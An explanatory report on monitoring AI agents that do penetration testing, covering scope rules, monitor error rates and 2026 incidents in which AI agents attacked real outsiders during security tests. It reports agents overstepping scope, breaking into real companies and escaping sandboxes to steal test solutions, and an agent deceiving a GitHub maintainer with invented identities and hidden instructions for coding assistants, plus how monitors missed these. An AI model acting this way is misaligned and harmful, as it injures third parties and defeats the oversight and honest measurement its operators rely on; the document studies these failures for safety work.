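# Monitoring AI agents that do penetration testing and other security work: telling sanctioned attacks from sabotage

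## What sanctioned security work is, and what a monitor of it has to decide

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Security firms now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that run commands, read the results and choose the next step without a person approving each one. Agents also write exploits and analyse malware. Writing an exploit means turning a known flaw into a program that breaks in, which proves that the flaw is real and lets the owner check that a repair holds. Analysing malware means taking hostile programs apart, or running them on an isolated machine, to learn what they do and how to detect them.

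Anyone who gives an AI agent access to real systems has reason to watch it, usually with a monitor, which is a program or second model that reads the agent's activity and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Scanning a network, guessing passwords or writing an exploit would be a clear sign of misbehaviour in most jobs, but these actions are a normal part of security work. The monitor therefore has to recognise an attack and also determine whether the right people authorised it and, if they did not, whether the agent or its user is at fault.

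### How the work proceeds and who permits it

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the two sides agree on rules and goals, which management approves. During discovery, the testers gather names and addresses, scan machines for open ports (numbered entry points at which programs accept connections) and compare the software they find with databases of known flaws. They then try to exploit those flaws in the attack phase. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, so testers use it to raise their privileges, install more tools and look for the next machine, which takes them back to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends in a list of weaknesses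 and ways to fix them. The guide warns that a test can damage or disable the systems it targets, and that having experienced testers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

An agent does the same work through tool calls, which are single actions such as a shell command or a web request. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a standard kit of attack tools and told it to gain administrator rights in a practice network of five Windows machines. A complete attempt, or run, took an average of 138 tool calls. The agent had to search shared folders, list user accounts and crack stored passwords, any of which would justify an alarm on an ordinary company network.

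Clients give permission for such work in writing. Under the contract, the parties also agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints that they settle before a test starts. The main part of this document is the scope, which sets out the targets and data the tester may touch and the techniques the tester may use. NIST recommends that the parties list the permitted addresses, add an "exclude list" of machines that nobody may test, and name forbidden activities, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". They should also agree on working hours, how to handle sensitive data, and whom to call if something breaks. If some of the client's systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing as well.

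Under the guide, the rules of engagement authorise acts that the client's policies normally prohibit, so a monitor cannot use those policies to judge what is legitimate. The testers also declare in advance the addresses they will work from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack and, if they like, set their intrusion detectors to ignore it. This does not help them catch a tester who exceeds the rules of engagement, because that traffic also comes from a declared address.

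### The same scan against two machines

Suppose a client permits tests of a web server at the address 192.0.2.17. The machine next to it, 192.0.2.18, holds the payroll, and the client has put it on the exclude list. The agent scans the thousand most common ports on the web server, finds a remote-login service and tries the user name "admin" with the manufacturer's default password. Both steps are sanctioned, but when the agent repeats them on the payroll machine, they are scope violations.

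The two cases share every feature that a detector uses to recognise an attack: the tool, its settings, the pattern of traffic and the guessed password. Only the last digit of the address differs, and a monitor needs the client's list to tell which address is authorised. If the client had listed the two machines the other way round, then without any change to the commands, the first two would be the violation and the second two the authorised test.

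*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whether a scan or exploit is a violation depends on the request that authorised the work, and cannot be determined from the action alone. One of its examples shows that an action can be a violation even when its target is permitted. An agent testing a helpdesk application was allowed to read the tickets visible to an analyst's account and told not to change who owned a ticket. It learned that ticket 8105 existed but was hidden from that account, and it found an internal address for reassigning tickets in the application's published interface description. The agent then proposed a call that would assign ticket 8105 to the analyst. The machine was in scope, the login was valid and the application documented the function, but the call was a scope violation because it would change the ticket's owner. A monitor that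 only checked targets against a list of permitted machines would have allowed it.

### The Iowa courthouse

Human guards have faced the same problem with human testers. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired the firm to test the security of its buildings and networks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed the two men to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but forbade them to force doors or subvert alarms. They found a door unlocked, let it lock, and reopened it by working the latch with a plastic cutting board. When an alarm went off, they waited for the police and showed them a letter naming state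 employees who could vouch for them.

The deputies rang some of the people on the letter and seemed satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He took the cutting board as proof that the men had forced the door, and believed they had also tried to switch off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not think the men had permission for physical intrusions. The pair spent nearly a day in jail and faced felony burglary charges. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) recall in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that a state trooper had met them inside another court building during the same engagement, checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

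The sheriff mainly disputed the source of the permission. He held that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises a state senate hearing on the case. According to that summary, the contract authorised lockpicking but provided for the court administration's approval of any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and officials knew of no request for an after-hours test. The two testers maintain that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. County offices shared the building and the sheriff was responsible for its security, but nobody had told the county. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. An outside law firm found the contract's wording ambiguous but saw no ill intent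 on either side, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The firm also found it unclear whether the courts' authority over security extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The men sued, and on 21 January 2026 the county and the sheriff agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* by their lawyer, Diaz (2026). The settlement counts against the arrest, and the testers regard it as confirmation that their work was authorised, but it ended the lawsuit without deciding what the contract allowed after midnight.

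There was little dispute about what the testers had done. They had explained how they got in and stayed to answer questions. The trooper and the deputies accepted the authorisation but the sheriff rejected it, and more evidence about the testers' actions would not have changed anyone's mind about who could give permission. A monitor that checks actions against a scope will repeat any errors in that scope, including a client's permission to attack something the client does not own. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, drew a parallel with network tests. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had typically considered a list of addresses from a client's security chief enough to permit testing, and that it was now asking when a lawyer should review the list.

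### Four cases behind one alarm

When an agent's action looks like an attack, there may be one of four explanations. The table applies them to the web server and the payroll machine.

| Case | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned action | The agent scans the web server | A scope that covers target and technique, given by someone entitled to give it |
| Scope violation in pursuit of the task | The agent tries the payroll machine because it expects to find the web server's password there | Target or technique outside the scope; a step that serves the assigned goal; open reporting; a halt once someone points out the limit |
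| Sabotage | The agent finds a serious hole in the web server and leaves it out of the report, or creates a hidden account for later use | Tool results that do not match the report; steps that the task does not need; attempts to hide them |
| Misuse by the human user | The user has no connection with the owner of either machine | The user's identity, the ownership of the targets, the missing consent |

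An agent sabotaging its client may well go outside the permitted scope to do it, but it can also sabotage the client while staying within scope. For example, it could deliberately leave a vulnerability out of its report after touching only permitted machines and running only authorized commands. No single tool call would reveal this. A reviewer would have to compare what the agent saw with what it reported, or know about the vulnerability beforehand.

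Telling overreach from sabotage requires evidence of purpose, and an agent's own account of its purpose is weak evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real outsiders during security exercises. It classed them as reckless pursuit of the assigned task, because the models never departed from the exercise and did not try to conceal what they did. It also withdrew some of its first explanation, which had relied on what the models said they believed. An agent's conduct is better evidence. A monitor can check whether a step helps the task, whether the agent covers it up, and what the agent does when it learns that the target is off limits.

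With misuse, the agent may do everything it is told, so its obedience doesn't show that the work is sanctioned. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign run through Claude (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods, the campaign involved reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft and the removal of data at about 30 organisations, and the operators split the attacks into small tasks and set up false personas. They posed to Claude as a security firm doing defensive tests, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A monitor that trusted the request would have seen an agent doing what a client had asked for. It would have needed evidence from outside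 the run to learn that the organisations had never agreed to a test.

Distinguishing overreach, sabotage and misuse matters because each needs a different remedy. Overreach calls for blocking the action and clarifying the scope. An agent that commits sabotage should lose its access, and everything it has already delivered needs checking. A user who misuses an agent should lose their account. Tightening the agent's scope wouldn't help in that case, because the user writes the scope.

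### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor usually gives each action or each run a numerical suspicion score, and flags whatever scores above a threshold that the operators choose. A trusted monitor runs on a model that its operators think is unlikely to work against them, usually one weaker than the monitored agent. Caldwell and colleagues credit trusted monitoring to *AI Control*, a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger.

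Several measures describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of bad actions that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that it flags. Neither depends on how common bad actions are, because each looks at only one of the two groups. The base rate is that missing quantity: the share of all actions that are bad before any monitor has looked. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on all three. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

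flag rate = r × b + f × (1 − b)

precision = (r × b) / flag rate

where the flag rate is the share of all actions that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. One can calculate the same measures for whole runs, but the figures are not interchangeable: a run of 138 tool calls gives the monitor 138 chances to raise a false alarm.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Caldwell and colleagues point out in *ScopeJudge* that a missed violation goes ahead against a real system, often one that belongs to a third party. A false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human reviewer, and after enough of them, reviewers learn to approve without reading.

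A monitor could score actions by how much they resemble an attack. The figures below are invented. They are based on bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, with averages of 0 for legitimate actions in ordinary office or programming work, 2 for legitimate actions in a penetration test, and 3 for bad actions in either setting.

| Suspicion score | Legitimate, ordinary work | Legitimate, penetration test | Bad actions |
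|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 34% | 14% | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | 14% | 34% | 14% |
| 2 to 3 | 2% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 14% | 34% |
| above 4 | 0% | 2% | 16% |

In ordinary work, a threshold of 2 works well. The monitor catches 84% of bad actions and flags about 2% of legitimate ones. In a penetration test, the same monitor still catches 84% of bad actions, but it flags half of the legitimate ones. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces the share of legitimate actions flagged to 16%, but the monitor then catches only 50% of bad actions. At a threshold of 4, it again flags about 2% of legitimate actions, but it misses five out of six bad ones.

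Suppose also that one action in a hundred is bad. Among 10,000 actions in ordinary work, the threshold of 2 produces about 84 correct flags and 225 false ones, so its precision is 27%. Among 10,000 actions in the penetration test, it produces the same 84 correct flags but 4,950 false ones, so its precision is below 2%.

The cause is that the scores of legitimate and bad actions are closer together in a penetration test. Scans, exploits and stolen passwords raise an action's score, and a legitimate test is full of them, so its scores rise towards those of the bad actions. The bad actions' scores don't rise to match, because an attack on the payroll machine looks the same as it does in ordinary work. On these assumptions, a randomly chosen bad action outscores a randomly chosen legitimate one 98 times in 100 in ordinary work, but only 76 times in 100 in the penetration test. Changing the threshold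 does not alter these figures, because it only changes how the errors are divided between missed attacks and false alarms.

To tell sabotage from sanctioned attacks, the monitor has to score something that sanctioned attacks lack, such as a target outside the scope. It would still miss an agent that found a vulnerability and didn't report it. That agent ran only permitted commands, which score like legitimate actions whether the monitor looks for signs of an attack or for something sanctioned attacks lack.

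## Security tests in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real outsiders

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked people and companies with no part in the test. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The testers had sanctioned hacking only inside the practice system. In the cases described in most detail, they had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. These classifiers are filters meant to stop misuse by detecting offensive-security content in a model's inputs and outputs.

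### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to search the records of its own security tests. By the next day it had found three cases, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The cases cover seven runs, and in each run a single agent worked actively for 10 to 34 hours.

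Each prompt gave the agent a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve from it, and told the agent it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, the agents had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could look for the flag. The testers meant the agents to attack only simulated machines, but relied on them being unable to reach anything else.

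The incident with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that was also the domain name of a real company. In four separate runs, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

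Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It did this because a document in the exercise told a fictional company's developers to install a package with that name, and no such package existed. The agent went to great lengths to open the account it needed, at one point trying to find money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the calendar showed 2026. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that machine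 to get into the company's database.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's web application. For most of the run, it treated the machines it encountered as part of the exercise. It stopped after it found that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge and concluded that the target was real.

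Anthropic has published much less about the fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task. After a preliminary look, Anthropic does not consider this incident more severe than the others.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of these attacks as they happened. The earliest of the first three attacks happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first group, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic later tried new monitors on these cases. The monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but the ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack.

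### Operational failure or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. It had told the models in their prompts that they were offline, so they arguably had reason to assume that anything they could reach was part of the simulation. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

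Six weeks later, in September, Anthropic revised both points. It attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The revision rests largely on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original tool calls, without the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret such evidence, but something about being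 deep in the task led it to a different answer. The internal model's restraint also looked less reassuring, because it went on attacking in most of the repeats.

Opus 4.7 fits the July reading better. It identified the company as real, but treated it as in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. A written scope might well have prevented the most damaging of the four incidents. It is less certain that one would have stopped Mythos 5, because that model explained away so much contrary evidence.

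METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in September to investigate all four incidents. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation since. Its 5 November report on Anthropic is about the company's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

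### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did tell its agents what they could attack. In late July 2026 it ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times, with seven models and two versions of a simulated network. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven, reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but the prompt did not explain what else they could or could not do online. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a summary of AISI's technical report, adds that an agent could solve both versions without going online.

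AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the 19 trace back to one agent, which was running on Mythos 5. It wrongly inferred that a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, was connected with the practice network. It submitted a malicious change to the project, then used a second invented identity to vouch for the change and press the maintainer to accept it. It also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to find. When people on GitHub challenged the code, the agent rewrote the record of its submission, apologised for what it called an "honest mistake" and tried to bring the same code back in another form. The maintainer refused it. A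 member of the public who suspected malware had opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

The other actions were smaller. One agent left a working access token for a GitHub account in public view, and agents in later runs found it and used the account, even though AISI had meant the runs to be separate. One of these later agents wrote ground rules for sharing the account. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the token, opened accounts with outside providers, and exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

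AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began. Its general security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff looked at the agent's activity, found the malicious submission and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring might not have flagged an agent that reached GitHub over an ordinary connection, and no one was reviewing the agents' actions before they took effect.

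AISI gave a reason for this gap in its technical report. As Pignati summarises it, live monitoring is hard in cyber evaluations because intended and unsanctioned behaviour both look like offensive hacking from the outside. AISI had met in practice the problem illustrated by the web server and the payroll machine. This explanation applies best to the malicious code, since the agents were supposed to produce attack code. It applies less well to the invented reviewers and the emails to strangers, which were not part of breaking into a closed practice network. However, the address alone would not have shown whether an action was sanctioned, because AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, and GitHub is an ordinary place to get them.

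### How much the test conditions explain

AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. In several runs, a faulty prompt put the real entry point out of scope, which left the agent no permitted way to succeed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the error cannot fully explain the behavior.

Outside commentators disagreed about how much the attacks needed explaining. The programmer Willison (2026) found them "entirely unsurprising", given an open internet connection and disabled filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the case "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not intend. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. There is little evidence for this, since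 AISI ran the test and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Willison's explanation is stronger, but it accounts only for how the agents could reach outsiders, not for why some chose to deceive them when most agents under the same conditions did not.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI restarted the worst run from just before the malicious submission, simulating every reply so that nothing could reach the real internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials.

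The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. They are right to find those three attacks concerning. The other 22 trials also bear on the dispute, because a plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks that 16 pieces of information about the target had not stopped. AISI's original prompt contained no such prohibition on involving outsiders.

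When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers found that it gave no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. A common bad argument was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would also have one. Another was that the date was 2026, which Mythos 5 had also cited in Anthropic's exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for this as indirect.

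To see whether other models did the same, they built 100 simulated exercises. Six of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in at least some runs. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the others exceeded 8%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a correct statement that the tool results were fabricated.

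Rates like these also depend heavily on the set-up. Two later Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, attempted delivery in 1% of AISI's runs or fewer. In Anthropic's own tests, the same two models took harmful actions or went out of bounds roughly 30% of the time. One exercise in those tests could be solved only by going outside the scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of its attempts at it. Newer Anthropic models also suspect more often that they are in an alignment test, so AISI cannot tell how much of their better conduct would carry over to situations they believed were real.

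### OpenAI, Meta and Google

The Hugging Face case was much larger. In July OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of security challenges, inside sandboxes, which are meant to be isolated environments. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which draws on METR's reading of the agents' messages, some agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat through an internal service for installing software, where they came across agents from other sandboxes. Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the challenge solutions. *AI Safety* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) dates these exchanges to 8–13 July. According to the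 AI Incident Database, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. By the end of the month OpenAI had found that the agents had reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

More disclosures followed in August. OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular, because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name, and Meta reported a problem in a third-party security test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite these disclosures as evidence that the problem affects more than one developer.

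There may have been fewer independent failures than announcements. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. Still, a shared fault in one supplier's environment could explain how several companies' models reached real systems.

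### Overreach, with some complications

Most of these incidents were scope violations in pursuit of the task, one of the four explanations of an alarm. No human user had set out to misuse the agents. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no coordination between agents in its four incidents. One of its results is in slight tension with its view that the models concealed nothing. Under later questioning, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

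AISI likewise concluded that its agents were trying to complete their assigned task. But the agent on GitHub lied persistently, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Concealment is usually a sign of sabotage, but this agent hid its intentions from the maintainer it was attacking, and AISI has not reported that the agent tried to hide anything from AISI. A monitor that treated every lie as sabotage would have misclassified this case, so monitors need to take into account whom the agent is deceiving.

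The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents were still trying to complete their assignment, but they were looking for solutions that would let them cheat on a test that OpenAI, their own operator, was running. A stolen solution would have worked against the people the agents were supposed to serve, because it would have given OpenAI a false measurement of what its models could do.

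## The view that offensive actions should be flagged by type

A monitor can flag exploit code, port scans and attempts to obtain passwords wherever they occur, without considering whether they were permitted, and leave people to handle the exceptions. Security products for ordinary computers contain many such rules. AI developers apply the same idea in their cyber classifiers, which the testers had switched off before most of the attacks of 2026.

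### Why a monitor might ignore permission

Monitoring by type takes little compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is the version for the general public and has stricter filters.) First, a probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. A second language model, which takes more compute, then reads only the traffic that the probe marks as cyber-related, and the filter combines its verdict with the probe's.

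Flagging actions by type can also be done without knowing anything about the engagement. A developer with a very large number of users cannot read each one's contract, and the dispute over the Iowa courthouse shows that even a contract may not settle whether an action was authorized.

The best argument for flagging by type is that it guards against misuse by people who falsely claim to have permission, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did when they posed as a security firm. A filter that responds only to the exploitation gives the same result whether or not the claim is true. The model's own judgement is a weaker safeguard here, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. But the same operators also split their attacks into small tasks, and a filter may pass a task that looks harmless by itself.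 Anthropic tries to counter this by weighting the classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, where "dual use" means useful to attackers and defenders alike.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, evading detection, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks, raising privileges | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
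| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, taking malware apart | Allow |

According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. The classifier cannot reliably determine either, so it blocks the whole category. In its statements about errors, Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a block that the classifier was not meant to make. Fable 5's refusal to carry out a sanctioned penetration test is not a false positive in this sense, because the filter has worked as designed, although the client who ordered the test would call it a false alarm.

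Anthropic also sets the threshold low on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers trigger on some requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" makes the classifiers more likely to catch harmful requests, and it means a user who gets slightly past them usually gains only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

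### Three attacks replayed

In September, Anthropic tested whether these filters would have stopped the attacks its models carried out during security exercises. It ran the classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 over records of three incidents: the malicious upload to PyPI, the attack on the company that shared a fictional target's name, and the scan of about 9,000 machines. All the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), on the system prompt and instructions. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the text described an offensive capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifiers routinely block.

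The researchers then used the probe to score the agents' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many from before the agent reached the public internet. In normal service, a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

This is a strong result against misuse. A criminal who gave Claude the same assignment would have lost the session before the agent ran a command. Disguising the assignment would probably not have helped for long, because the commands set off the filter too. Anthropic believes it would be very difficult to use Claude for this kind of attack with the filters of Fable or Opus 5 in place.

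The same result doesn't help someone supervising a sanctioned test tell when it went wrong. The attack by Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 2,070 actions. It spent roughly the first 1,800 on the machine it was supposed to attack, then found the real company at action 1,816 and broke in. If each action counts as one turn, a flag rate of 40% means about 830 flags. Only some 260 actions came after the discovery. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, about 570 flags would have fallen on the permitted part of the run, and the first flag after the discovery would have looked the same as those before it.

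Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cyber evaluations because they flag so often that an exercise would end before the agent had finished reading its instructions.

OpenAI has similarly said that it believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The same reservation probably applies, because the agents were working on ExploitGym, whose tasks require working exploits. A filter that blocks exploit writing would have prevented the attack by making it impossible to run the test.

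An exemption for sanctioned hacking can also let real attacks through. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier checks proposed actions against blocking rules. The classifier is instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag activity. Anthropic calculated that it would have blocked 66% of the agent's actions in the PyPI case and 55% in the Opus 4.7 case, but only 7% in the case of the internal research model that scanned the 9,000 machines. The company suggests that this last run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. If so, the exemption that makes the classifier usable in exercises would also have allowed most of a real attack.

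### Coding agents that look like intruders

Rules based on the type of action should work best in ordinary office and programming work, where attacks are out of place, but AI agents have made even this less certain. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* draws on seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the security company's detection software on customers' Windows machines. In that data, coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off rules written for human intruders.

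Sophos counted the machines on which an agent's activity triggered a rule. Among the rules that block an action, credential access accounted for 56.2% of the total and execution (running suspicious commands) for 28.8%. Among the rules that only record activity, the largest categories were evasion of defences, at 38.5%, and command and control, at 34.0%, which covers the techniques intruders use to communicate with machines they have taken over.

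In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from python.org using certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse to fetch files, and a rule blocked the attempt. The agent tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to another built-in tool, bitsadmin, which a second rule blocked. Sophos notes that such switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. In another case, an add-on for Claude Code that automates web browsing ran a command to decrypt the browser's stored credentials. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign.

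Sophos nevertheless thinks the rule was right to fire, because decrypting stored credentials is risky whoever does it. It would keep some rules as they are and adjust others to recognise known agents. This is a reasonable defence of the rules as protection for the machine, but it does little to help anyone infer intent from an alarm, because routine work now triggers the same alarm.

The percentages show how the alarms divide among categories. They are not false-positive rates, and Sophos does not report how many agents ran without triggering any rule. Sophos also describes the data as a first, short sample.

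### A test with matched pairs

A developer with a business in this field published a more direct measurement in August 2026. Their monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful agent sessions, but also 48.8% of matching benign ones. Most of the blocks came from rules about single actions: writing to system folders, using the sudo command to gain administrator rights, and creating files that restart a program after a reboot. In matched pairs from an outside collection, the rule on gaining higher privileges fired on 33 harmful and 33 benign sessions. Agents doing normal administration also used sudo.

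When the developer reduced the weight of these rules, the share of benign sessions that the monitor blocked fell to 4.7%, and the share of harmful sessions it blocked fell to 9.1%. The monitor was then about twice as likely to block a harmful session as a benign one, but it missed ten out of eleven harmful sessions.

The test is small, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. If the 66 sessions on which the privilege rule fired are independent, an even split is still compatible with a rule that fires up to about 1.6 times as often on harmful sessions as on benign ones. The developer also admits that an accompanying paper gives two conflicting versions of the main figures. The developer's commercial interest is another reason for caution, although the result reflects badly on its own product.

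Matching also makes the task harder than in everyday traffic, because it removes the many benign sessions that look nothing like an attack. The 48.8% is therefore not an estimate of false alarms in a typical company. But the matched condition is closer to security work, where sanctioned and harmful actions are of the same types.

### What the developers disclose about false alarms

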